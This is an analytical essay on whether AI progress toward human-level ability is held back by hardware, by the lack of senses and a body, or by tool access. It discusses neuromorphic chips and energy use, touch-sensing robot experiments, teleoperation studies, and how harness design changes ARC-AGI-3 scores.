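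Event-driven chips therefore suit tasks in which little happens most of the time. Riaz's *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* gives the example of cameras whose pixels respond only when the scene changes. Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* describes a chip that ignores normal heartbeats and, in simulated tests, flagged irregular ones within a fifth of a beat with 98% accuracy. A language model has fewer idle periods, because every token requires a new calculation.

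Some chips also use analogue values. A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, and keeps that resistance when the power is off. Its conductance, the inverse of resistance, can therefore store a weight. The current through it is the voltage times the conductance. If two memristors have conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens and input voltages of 0.2 and 0.1 volts, their currents are 0.6 and 0.5 microamps. If both currents flow into one wire, they add up to 1.1 microamps, so the circuit has done two multiplications and an addition without fetching anything from memory.

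Computing in memory with memristors saves energy but makes the arithmetic less reliable. Zheng and Valov (2026) point out in *利用物理特性实现存内计算* ("Using physical properties to compute in memory") that identical memristors can respond differently to the same pulse, and that a single memristor's response changes with repeated use. In phase-change memristors, which store values by melting and recrystallising a material, the stored values also drift over time.

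### Twenty watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to Riaz. The table compares this with several machines. The figures for Loihi 2, the H100 and the Jetson Orin Nano (a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras) are Abreu and colleagues' energy per token multiplied by their tokens per second. Those for NorthPole come from DeBole and colleagues, and the one for Colossus 2 is Epoch AI's estimate.

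| System | Power | Equivalent in brains |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson, with a 400-million-weight model | 10 W | 0.5 |
| Loihi 2, with a 370-million-weight model (estimate) | 17 W | 0.8 |
| H100, with a 370-million-weight model and one user | 120 W | 6 |
| One NorthPole server | 1.7 kW | 83 |
| One NorthPole rack | 30 kW | 1,500 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 47 million |

Comparing the efficiency of computers and brains is only useful when they do the same task. The Jetson uses half as much power as a brain, but that doesn't make it twice as efficient, because it does so much less. Colossus 2 serves a great many people at once, so its total power use can't be compared directly with that of one brain.

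A person speaking 150 words a minute uses 8 joules of brain energy per word. Six NorthPole servers running an 8-billion-weight model drew 10 kilowatts and produced 10,341 tokens a second, which is about 1 joule per token. At the usual rate of four tokens to three words, that comes to 1.3 joules per word, about a sixth of what the speaker's brain uses. This comparison may understate the brain's efficiency, because the person's words may well be more valuable and the brain is also running a body while it talks.

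A brain uses 576,000 joules over an eight-hour working day. At 1 joule per token, a model could generate 576,000 tokens for the same work before it used more energy than the brain. If the work needed a better model that used 20 joules per token, the limit would be about 29,000 tokens, which a model that reasons at length could easily exceed. Whether the brain or the model uses less energy therefore depends on how large a model the work requires and how much text it generates.

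The brain clearly uses less energy to learn. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) reports that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours. A brain uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours in 32 years, so GPT-3 took as much energy as 230 brains would over that time, and it still knew less than an adult about many things. However, developers use this energy only once per model. Divided among a million users, it comes to 1.3 kilowatt-hours each, which a brain uses in less than three days.

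### Three chips against Nvidia's

The case for brain-like hardware would be strongest if it made learning more efficient, but the most publicised experiments used networks that had already been trained on other machines.

The language model that Abreu and colleagues ran on Loihi 2 avoids most multiplication. Its main weights are all either zero or plus or minus the same number, so the chip mostly adds, subtracts or skips. They estimated from a preliminary build that it would generate 41.5 tokens a second at 0.4 joules each. A conventional model of similar size on the Jetson generated about 14 tokens a second at 0.7 joules each. By that estimate, Loihi 2 would be about three times as fast and use a little over half the energy per token.

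But the two machines ran different models. The one on Loihi 2 averaged 39.6% on six multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 33%. A slightly larger model on the Jetson, with similar speed and energy use, averaged 51.1%. The Jetson models also used 16-bit numbers, while the Loihi 2 version stored its weights in 8 bits or fewer. Intel's Loihi 2 also benefits from a newer manufacturing process than the Jetson's.

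Abreu and colleagues also ran their own model on an H100, which gives a fairer comparison. When it generated text for one user, the H100 used 25 times as much energy per token as Loihi 2. When it read a 16,000-token prompt, which it can process in parallel, it used a quarter as much as Loihi 2. A data centre can narrow the gap in text generation by serving many users at once.

The best same-generation comparison is for IBM's NorthPole chip. The Next Platform reports that it processed 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100, which has a similar manufacturing process, area and number of transistors. NAND Research (2023) reports that the tests used standard image-recognition networks and puts NorthPole's advantage over the newer H100 at only a factor of five. These factors measure speed and energy, not accuracy, but low-precision numbers need not make a network less accurate. Running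 on NorthPole, DeBole and colleagues' language model averaged 56.8% on 19 tests, against 56.4% for the original.

Modha (2024), who leads IBM's NorthPole project, claims in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* that the chip runs language models with 72.7 times better energy efficiency and 46.9 times faster responses than graphics chips. Each number comes from a comparison with a different graphics chip under different conditions, so combining them into a single advantage would be misleading. The energy figure is for very fast responses, when a graphics chip can't serve many users at once, and the speed figure is for the most energy-efficient operation.

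DeBole and colleagues measured whole servers but did not compare them with graphics chips. Their 84 NorthPole cards use at most 4.6 of the servers' 10 kilowatts, and the rest goes to ordinary processors, fans and other parts. An efficiency claim based on the cards alone would therefore leave out more than half the electricity. The design also takes up a lot of space, since just storing a model's trillion 4-bit weights would require about 2,600 NorthPole chips, or nine racks.

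NorthPole is also less like a brain than its predecessor, TrueNorth, because IBM kept the local memory but dropped the pulses. The Next Platform reports that NorthPole was about 4,000 times faster on an object-detection test.

In July 2026, researchers led by Yang Yuchao reported in *Science* an in-memory chip that builds a three-dimensional model of the brain's folded surface for medical use. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reports that this takes less than half a second. The team claims the chip is 50 to 478 times faster than an Nvidia A100. The title of Peking University's announcement, *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026), could easily be misread, because the chip doesn't think at the speed of a brain.

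This comparison did use the same task. Zheng and Valov add that the result holds for the paper's error tolerance and level of surface detail, so it may not carry over to other settings. The Chinese chip's speed is more impressive because it was made with an old 40-nanometre process, but the A100 dates from 2020 and Nvidia has released several generations since. The factor of 478 is for speed, while the university's energy figures, a 12- to 25-fold saving, are against other specialised chips.

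Keeping the network's weights in memory can't account for most of the speedup. Zheng and Valov write that moving the weights takes about a quarter of the processing time on conventional hardware, so eliminating that delay would make the task only about 1.33 times faster. Much of the rest presumably comes from building the circuit for one algorithm. The program must repeatedly decide how far ahead to calculate, and the chip uses the drift of its memristors to set the size of each step instead of searching for it. This is an ingenious use of a defect, but it is little evidence of whether such hardware would help a machine learn law or chemistry.

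Riaz expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside graphics chips rather than replace them, and these results fit that view. Neuromorphic chips save energy on some work, but the savings shrink when the ordinary chip used for comparison is newer or busier.

### The hardware lottery

Even if any digital chip can imitate another, hardware can still determine which ideas researchers pursue. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title as a term for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better.

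Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large parallel calculations involved. Deep networks became widely used only after people repurposed graphics chips designed for video games and films. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

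Hooker thinks the same thing could be happening to other ideas now. Capsule networks, a design meant to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built to multiply large tables of numbers. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so companies design chips for methods that already make money. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, the networks behind most language models. Chips now suit them so well that developers may neglect alternatives, such as models that write by gradually refining a whole passage.

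This is the most plausible version of the claim that we need different hardware, but it is hard to test because, as Hooker admits, nobody can easily tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other machines. Neural networks worked on small problems in the 1980s, long before the hardware suited them, so a very promising brain-like method should show some of its advantages in small, slow simulations today. It might not if those advantages appeared only at large scale, as many of deep learning's did.

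### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has considered a more radical break with ordinary computers. Digital chips must be made precisely and run at fairly high power so that the same program behaves identically on all of them. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) describes cheap, low-power analogue hardware as an alternative. Each device would be slightly different and would learn to use its own peculiarities. Hinton calls this mortal computation because the knowledge would work only on the device that learned it and would be lost when that device stopped working.

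The device would need a different way to learn. Backpropagation requires knowing how a small change in each part affects the output, and nobody knows that exactly for an irregular analogue device. Hinton therefore proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm. As *NetworkFF* (2025) explains, the algorithm adjusts each layer to increase a score called goodness when the network is shown real data, and to decrease it when the network is shown false data. Each layer learns from its own activity, so nothing has to travel backwards through the network.

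Synced (2022) reports that the method made 1.4% errors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, about as good as backpropagation. It also mentions Hinton's suggestion that networks with a trillion weights might one day run on a few watts. MNIST is very easy by current standards, so the result is weak evidence for that suggestion. Hinton wrote in 2023 that backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analogue hardware.

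The knowledge in a mortal device also can't be copied. The 8-billion-weight model on NorthPole takes up about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and a fast network link can send that to another machine in under a second. A mortal device would have to teach its successor by example, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". If training an analogue device took a hundredth of the energy of training a digital model, training 1,000 devices separately would still take ten times as much energy as training one digital model and copying it.

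Thousands of digital copies of a model can also train on different material and then average the changes to their weights, so that each copy learns from all of it. Hinton concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge.

Ororbia and Friston disagree and argue that AGI may need mortal computation. One of their reasons is the energy that ordinary chips use to move data. But NorthPole avoids most of that movement while still using digital weights that anyone can copy, so saving the energy doesn't require mortality. Their deeper reason is that intelligent behaviour is inseparable from staying alive in life-threatening surroundings. That may well explain why intelligence evolved, but it doesn't show which ability a machine would lose if it had a backup.

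### A test of learning

A decisive test would have to compare how well both kinds of hardware learn. Each would get the same new task, data and starting knowledge, and would use the learning method that suits it best. The experimenter would measure all the electricity used, including that of any ordinary computer that helps, and report the skill gained per joule and the skill level at which further training stopped helping.

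Suppose a system on graphics chips and one on brain-like chips both start at 40% on a set of unseen problems. The graphics chips reach 70% with 10 megajoules, a gain of 3 points per megajoule. The brain-like chips reach 64% with 1 megajoule, a gain of 24 points per megajoule, and then stop improving. The brain-like chips are eight times as efficient but end up less skilled, so they would save electricity without leading to greater ability. The claim that they make something new possible would be much stronger if they went on to reach 85% while the graphics chips stayed at 70% however long they trained.

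Even then, the result might be due to the learning method rather than the hardware. To check, the experimenter should also simulate the brain-like method on the graphics chips. If the simulation also reached 85%, researchers would have found a better way to learn that didn't strictly require new chips. The simulation's energy use would show how much the hardware contributed.

Points per joule can mislead because early gains usually take little energy, so both systems should also be compared at the same level of skill. An easy task such as MNIST would make the systems look equal because both get nearly everything right. The result could also depend on how much engineering each system had received, since thousands of people have spent years improving software for graphics chips.

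None of the three hardware experiments was a test of this kind. The Peking University chip used a fixed network, and Abreu and colleagues adapted a finished model. DeBole and colleagues trained their model for up to two weeks on eight H100s to adapt it to NorthPole's low-precision numbers. Hooker cites a smaller step from 2018, in which Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues trained networks with analogue memory and matched the accuracy of ordinary training. Those networks were tiny compared with a language model, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well at the scale where backpropagation has done best.

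## Whether machines lack senses and a body

Turing could not decide whether a child machine should begin with chess or with sense organs. People who favour the sense organs make at least three claims. Some hold that words mean nothing to a system that has never dealt with the things they stand for, so even a purely intellectual machine needs senses and perhaps a body. Others say that robots are clumsy because their sensors, especially for touch, are too poor. Still others think the sensors are good enough, but that robots have too little recorded experience to learn from.

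The claim about meaning matters under every definition of human-level AI, but poor sensors and scarce robot data matter only if the definition includes physical work. Deprivation tests suit the claim about meaning, and substitution and relief tests can show what limits a robot.

### Symbols and what they stand for

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each entry would lead to more Chinese words, never to an actual horse or cup. The AI programs of the time had the same problem. *LLMs and the ZPD* (Wallis, 2026) gives the example of a program that stores the statement ON(BRICK_2, BRICK_3) and reasons correctly from it, though only the programmer connects BRICK_2 with an actual brick. Harnad called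 this the symbol grounding problem and suggested using neural networks to connect symbols with sensory input.

Around 1990, Rodney Brooks instead built robots that linked sensing directly to movement, with no central store of symbols. The problem hardly arises for such robots, because a machine can steer round a chair without having a symbol for chairs. Wallis sides with Brooks, but he places meaning in the relationship between an agent and its surroundings rather than in the body as such. His example is a simulated robot vacuum cleaner that finds its way through a maze by recalling which behaviours followed one another last time. It has no map and, being simulated, no physical body.

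Language models are hard to reconcile with the early views of Harnad and Brooks. A model trained only on text is very close to Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary, so it should be hopeless. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks concedes that language models became fluent without the grounding in experience that everyone had thought necessary. One can still argue that they are fluent without understanding. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) counts embodiment among four ingredients, besides language, of achievements such as symphonies and scientific theories, and attributes the current limits of chatbots to the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness. Testing such a claim requires naming a task that a system without a body should fail.

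The lack of a body would most obviously show in questions about the physical world. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) trained a fairly small model, with 8 billion weights, on human demonstrations, robot recordings and simulated experience. The model averaged 72.5 on 28 tests of physical understanding, about the same as general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra. Such training seems to be an efficient way to reach that level, but it may not be the only one. The general-purpose models learn from images as well as text, so the comparison doesn't show whether text alone would be enough. The tests also measure only answers to questions, and a system can know that a full cup spills when tilted without being able to carry one.

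### What people know without sight or hearing

People who have been blind from birth or soon after provide a natural test of whether a word's meaning depends on sensory experience. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl's use of words about seeing. When they told her at the age of three to look up, she kept her head still and raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their faces upwards. When they told her she could touch a table but not look at it, she only tapped it, and when they said she could look, she ran her hands all over it. She had worked out that looking means exploring with one's main sense and differs from merely touching.

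Colour is a harder case because no other sense can detect it. In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared blind and sighted adults and found that the blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. Yet they reasoned about colour much as sighted people do. They expected two bananas or two stop signs to share a colour, but not two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They could also reason the same way about invented objects. The facts they had missed were mostly arbitrary, and they had presumably learned the rest from conversation and reading.

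This is fairly good evidence that language can convey a lot of knowledge about a sense the learner lacks, as it must for a language model. But the blind participants could hear, touch and move, and they knew from experience what an object is and what it is for two things to be alike in some way.

Deafblind people have less sensory input. Helen Keller could see and hear until she was nineteen months old, so Marie Heurtin, who was born deaf and blind in France in 1885, is a closer test. She had no language when she arrived at a convent school at ten. A nun there taught her a sign for a pocket knife she was fond of, so her first word was grounded in something she could hold. She went on to learn many more signs and to read Braille. Many other children born deafblind acquire little language, but it is hard to tell whether their missing senses are the reason, because the illnesses that cause deafblindness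 often damage the brain as well, and few of these children have had such a persistent teacher.

Cases like these show that a mind can do without sight, hearing, or both, but they can't show that it could do without any senses at all. Nobody could test that on a person, because a person with no senses would have no way to learn anything or to show what they had learned.

### Lighting a match with numb fingers

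The same kind of test gives a very different result for dexterity. Brooks describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who has studied human touch for decades at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to pick up a match, drops one and can't retrieve it from the table, then fumbles to turn another the right way round. Brooks says she takes four times as long, about 28 seconds.

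She did light it, though, and she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and in her muscles. She had also learned to handle matches with feeling in her fingertips, and lost that feeling just before the test. A reader of Brooks's essay objected that such a person may struggle with a task that a learner that had never relied on touch could master from other inputs. Keller's case has the opposite problem, because her early experience made her deprivation look less serious than it was.

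Somebody who never had touch would be a fairer comparison. Another reader mentioned a woman born without it who lives independently and holds down a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity is nothing like what factory work or nursing requires. He can find the item he wants in a pocket of his bag that he can't see into, which nobody could do without touch. Her case suggests that someone born without touch can do legal work but probably not nursing.

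### A person at the controls

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that robotics is "an algorithms problem, not a hardware or data problem". His evidence is that people need very little training to operate today's robots remotely and do useful work with them. He thinks an algorithm that learned as well as a person would largely solve robotics, and that because companies lack one, they have to send robots into a thousand different homes to learn to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

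Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, measured how well people can do ten tasks through a robot, including folding a towel, pouring water, uncapping a pen and scooping rice. People did each task 40 times with their bare hands and 40 times with each of several kinds of controls for a pair of robot arms. The table totals their results.

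| Method | Successes in 400 attempts | Average times for the ten tasks, added up |
|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 397 | 137 seconds |
| Virtual-reality controls | 309 | 1,465 seconds |
| Copy of the robot's arm, moved by hand | 328 | 1,090 seconds |
| The same idea, with force feedback | 360 | 990 seconds |
| Copy of the arm, with learned guidance | 394 | 844 seconds |

Without the learned guidance, operators succeeded in 77 to 90% of attempts, compared with 99% by hand. So Patel is right that the equipment can do most of the job for chores like these. His remark that operators need very little training has less support. Zhou and colleagues recruited people with more than three months' experience for the bare-hand and virtual-reality trials. *Adaptor* (2026), a study of a different system for assisting operators, found that success rose with practice.

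The success rates don't show how slow the work was. Even with force feedback, the operators took about seven times as long as the work took with bare hands, and with virtual reality nearly eleven times. If Zhou and colleagues had allowed only three times the bare-hand average, most of the remote attempts would have counted as failures. Slow robots can still be useful because they can work around the clock, but at an eighth of a person's speed, a robot would do only three hours' worth of a person's hand work a day.

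Some of the slowness comes from the controls rather than the robot. The learned guidance cut the total time by almost a quarter compared with the plain copy of the arm, even though the robot arms were no better. Delay has a similar effect. An operator who sees a cup slip a fifth of a second after it happens will tighten the grip too late, while a program on the robot could respond at once.

In extreme cases the person does worse than the program. In *SLIM* (2025), a four-legged robot with an arm had to find and pick up a cube, and human operators were slower and less accurate than the learned program. They misjudged distances through a single camera, found it hard to coordinate the arm with the legs, and tired despite a break at least every half hour. Judging the robot's body by their scores would have underrated it. *SAPS* (2026) reports something similar from thirteen people who used a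 real robot arm. They succeeded more often when they shared control with a learned program than when they steered alone, and shared control also beat the program alone.

The test is most informative when a person and a program control the same robot. In *Teleopit* (2026), operators of a humanoid robot took a bottle from a table and put it into a box in 96 of 100 attempts. Two programs trained on recordings of those 96 successes succeeded in 18 and 19 of 20 attempts, so on this task they did almost as well as the operators. *TEAR* (2026) found a much larger gap on a different pick-and-place task. On a real robot, the program alone succeeded half the time. When it could pass control to a remote operator, the success rate rose to 90%, close to that of continuous remote operation, so the robot's body could do more than the program achieved alone.

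Patel's claim that data isn't the problem depends on how widely a robot can apply what it learns from each demonstration. Suppose a robot needs 100 one-minute demonstrations to learn a task, and housework consists of 1,000 tasks. Recording them all would take about 1,700 hours, less than a year's work for one operator. If every task needed its own demonstrations in 100 different homes, recording them would take more than 80 years of work, which a large company could still afford. But the company could not record demonstrations of tasks that nobody had thought to list. A robot that learned as a person does would need far fewer recordings, so the shortage of data and the weakness of the learning method are largely the same problem.

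### What a sense of touch adds

Most people who operate a robot remotely get little or no sense of touch from it, so their performance can't show how much touch would help. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, operators with force feedback succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 82% for those who moved a copy of the arm without it. The two sets of controls also differed in other ways, so force feedback may not account for the whole gain.

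Funk, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Tactile Sensing for Imitation Learning*, ran a proper relief test, also with matches. Their robot had to strike a long match, held in a two-fingered gripper, on a strip of paper. A person guided the arm by hand through 20 demonstrations, which took about an hour. The researchers then trained programs on these demonstrations with and without readings from a touch sensor in the gripper, kept the networks the same size, and gave each type of program 30 attempts.

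The best program lit the match 20% of the time with a camera alone and 80% of the time with a camera and touch. Touch alone was not enough either, and programs that relied on it mostly struck in the wrong place. The camera-only program usually found the right place but misjudged the contact. It never touched the paper in 27% of its attempts, pressed too lightly in 17% and pressed too hard in 23%. On a second task, wiping a line off a whiteboard, the success rate was 13% without touch and 80% with it.

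Funk and colleagues also tried giving the camera-only program more demonstrations instead of a touch sensor. With 70 demonstrations, it came close to what the program with touch had achieved with 20. But when the researchers switched to thinner matches or a different striking paper, the camera-only program still did worse than the one with touch, most clearly with the new striking paper.

They also found that training with touch can partly substitute for having a touch sensor later. They trained one program with touch readings that they hid at random half the time, then tested it with the camera alone. It succeeded 40% of the time, twice as often as the program trained without touch. Apparently it had learned to see some signs of contact that the other program missed. A company could therefore get some of the benefit by collecting touch data in the laboratory and selling robots without the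 sensor.

The learning method was also a bottleneck. With the same camera and touch data, a robot using an established method called Diffusion Policy lit the match only 30% of the time. Switching to Funk and colleagues' own method raised the success rate by 50 percentage points, nearly as much as the 60 gained by adding the touch sensor. This resembles the minimum formula. The researchers designed the winning method and probably tuned it more carefully than its rivals, so the exact size of the 50-point gain is somewhat uncertain.

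### Brooks's case against learning from video

Brooks published his essay in September 2025, after the humanoid makers Tesla and Figure had both said they would train their robots mainly on video of people doing things. He thinks this will fail because video doesn't record touch, stretch or force, and so leaves out most of what a skilled hand uses. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Researchers have identified fifteen families of nerve cells involved in touch, and other sensors in the muscles and tendons detect stretch and force.

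The usual answer is that learning from huge amounts of data has worked before, for speech, images and text. Brooks replies that in each case engineers prepared the data with methods that fit human perception. Speech programs first cut the microphone signal into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers developed to keep speech intelligible. Image networks copy a structure that biologists found in the visual system of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text already divided into common pieces of words. People had long known how to record sound, pictures and language and play them back to someone else, but nobody has a comparable way to record touch, so there is no suitable data to learn from.

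Brooks also doubts that companies are teaching their robots the right thing. Most train a policy, a program that turns current sensor readings into the next movement. He suspects that people instead follow a plan with several stages and use touch to adjust it as they go.

One of his readers raised the best objection to this. Sceptics once said that language models also lacked the right kind of data, because they had words but not the things that words refer to, yet the models became fluent. Enough video might likewise teach machines to use hands. The comparison has a weakness, because writers include what a reader needs to understand a text, while nobody films a hand to show how hard it squeezes. But video does carry some of that information, or Funk and colleagues' camera-only program would not have improved so much with more demonstrations.

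The match experiment supports Brooks's view that touch is valuable but counts against his view of how much touch sensing a robot needs. He wrote that such tasks would require better touch sensing than any laboratory had built. Five months before he wrote this, Funk and colleagues had published their first results, using a single type of sensor and a two-fingered gripper. Their robot had an easier job than the woman with numb fingers, though, because it started with the match in its grip, while she spent most of her time getting hold of one and turning it round.

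Brooks's other objection to humanoids has nothing to do with learning. If engineers double a robot's height and keep its proportions, its mass goes up eightfold, and so does the energy it needs to stay upright. When it falls, that energy goes into whatever it hits. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot. A substitution test would miss this completely, because an operator could do every task perfectly through a machine that no nurse could safely stand beside. (Brooks has a commercial interest here, since his own company makes warehouse robots on wheels.)

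### Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes

Robot-learning groups have answered this kind of pessimism mostly with results. Brooks wrote that human-like robot hands in impressive videos do one task and don't generalise well beyond it. Five months earlier, the company Physical Intelligence had tested a robot model called π0.5 in three homes that were not in its training data. According to *π0.5* (2025), the model consistently succeeded at putting things in drawers, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink, with furniture and objects that were new to it.

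These are advances on earlier robots, but such chores require little sense of touch. Brooks quotes an estimate by his colleague Benjie Holson that robots trained on demonstrations are accurate to one to three centimetres. That is precise enough to handle laundry but not buttons.

New tasks are much harder for the model than new rooms. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5 on tasks from its training and on unseen ones, where its success rate averaged 24%. On the unseen tasks, it managed to close a microwave and turn off a light, but failed to close a laptop or put an umbrella in a stand. Its scores on familiar tasks were very uneven. It always managed to take meat off a grill and put a bottle in a wine rack, and it closed a jar 87% of the time, but it never fitted a piece onto a square peg or a shape into a shape sorter. Both of those tasks need an exact fit, so Holson's point about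 centimetres matters most there, though a better learning method might improve the scores without any new sensor. The tasks appear to be simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real robots.

Poor sensing and poor learning both hold robots back, but on different tasks. The evidence from remote operation favours Patel's view that learning is the obstacle when a robot clears a table. Better learning alone would not help a robot find keys at the bottom of a bag, because even a human operator would fail without touch. Neither obstacle looks fundamental. Touch sensors already improve results, and a group at MIT has built a glove-like device that lets a person move a robot hand with touch sensors while feeling forces at the joints. The device is a start towards making the recordings that Brooks says are missing.

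Scientific American reports two forecasts from 2025 of how long the work will take. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that such robots use, called the remaining gap a "few-years-away problem". Brooks expects it to take more than ten years before anyone makes a profit from humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity. His forecast is the more precise, and it would be refuted if anyone profited from such a robot before September 2035. A fairer test of his argument about video would compare two robots with equally good hands and the same learning method, one trained on video alone and the other on the same scenes with touch data added. If the video-trained robot could fasten buttons and sort the contents of a bag as reliably as the other, he would be wrong about the data.

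### Grounding without a body

These robot results don't settle whether a machine that only thinks needs a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that it doesn't. They define grounding as a system's symbols getting consistent meanings from something outside the symbols, and embodiment as physical presence in space. A body provides grounding, but they think a digital environment with stable rules can too.

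They define intelligence as the possession of four properties and ask of each whether it requires a body:

- Motivation requires a way to tell better states from worse ones. Those values have to come from outside the symbols, but people's ratings of a model's answers can supply them.
- Prediction needs no grounding at all, as language models have shown.
- Understanding cause and effect requires acting and seeing what happens, which a program can do with files, websites and other software.
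- Learning from experience requires feedback and a method of improving. Programs have learned chess and Go beyond human level in this way without touching a board.

If intelligence is nothing more than these four properties, and none of them requires a body, the conclusion follows. It depends mostly on the definition, and Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could lead to different conclusions. For example, they treat physical intuition as unnecessary for intelligence. That might not hold under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, since it includes visual processing.

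Ma and Narayanan's main illustration is a language model that lives on the internet, keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and has to earn a set sum by a deadline. A cooperative person helps by doing only what the model asks, such as getting past a website's check for bots. Ma and Narayanan think an ideal version of the model could do arbitrarily complex tasks as well as that person. But the helper acts as the model's body whenever it needs one, which matters a good deal to whether the model could replace a worker, though hardly at all to whether it can think. They also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because a digital world as rich as the physical one is hard to build.

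Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers. They hypothesise that general intelligence requires embodiment, though embodiment may not be enough. Their main reason is that all the agents people agree are generally intelligent have bodies, and that intelligence increases gradually from octopuses and chimpanzees to people. But all of those agents are also made of living cells, and evolution had no way to produce a mind without a body, so these examples can't show which of their shared features general intelligence requires.

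The two groups disagree less than it seems, because Fellous and colleagues count a simulated body in a simulated world as embodiment, and Ma and Narayanan don't. Both would accept that an agent might become intelligent inside a good enough physics simulation. They still disagree about a program that can act only on files and websites. Researchers could address that with a relief test. They would train two copies of a model with the same amount of computation, one on text and software alone and the other partly on experience in a simulated body, then compare them on law, mathematics and planning. If the copy with the body did clearly better, Fellous and colleagues' hypothesis would gain its first direct support. *PhysBrain 1.5* is the closest to such a test so far. Its developers report that training on physical experience left its general abilities intact, but they had no matched copy without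 that experience to show whether it helped.

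## Whether the connection to tools and software holds machines back

Most office work requires a computer, access to the right programs and files, colleagues to ask, and some memory of what happened earlier in the day, but not a robot body. Some developers think leading models already have much of the ability to do this work, and that poor access to these things hides it. A rival view is that weak learning is the main problem, and that better access would only let a model get further into a job before that weakness showed.

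A relief test can compare these views by keeping the model fixed and improving the software around it, which developers call a harness. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that the harness provides tools and controls what information the model receives, what it retains and when it runs. If access is the bottleneck, a better harness should raise the model's score a lot.

### Games without instructions

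The clearest test of this kind uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games from ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, with no words or familiar symbols. Nothing moves until the player acts, so thinking slowly is not a disadvantage.

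The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

If people need 10 actions to finish a level and the model needs 20, the model scores 25% for that level. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Unfinished levels score nothing, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. A model that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 47%.

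ARC Prize's claim that people can solve all of the games is true in a limited sense, because the foundation kept only games that at least two of ten testers from the public finished. The human action count for each level comes only from people who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026.

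### One model, two harnesses

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a private set of games with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

The two harnesses differ in what information they keep for the model during a game. Astra reasons privately before it makes a move. The Standard harness discards that reasoning after each move and carries forward only the notes that the model writes in its visible reply. According to OpenAI, it also drops the oldest part of the game's record once the record exceeds 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, it summarises the older material instead of deleting it, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

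ARC Prize ran both harnesses with different amounts of reasoning. The table gives four of its six settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two published scores come from different settings, but the gap is still 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for its best run compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

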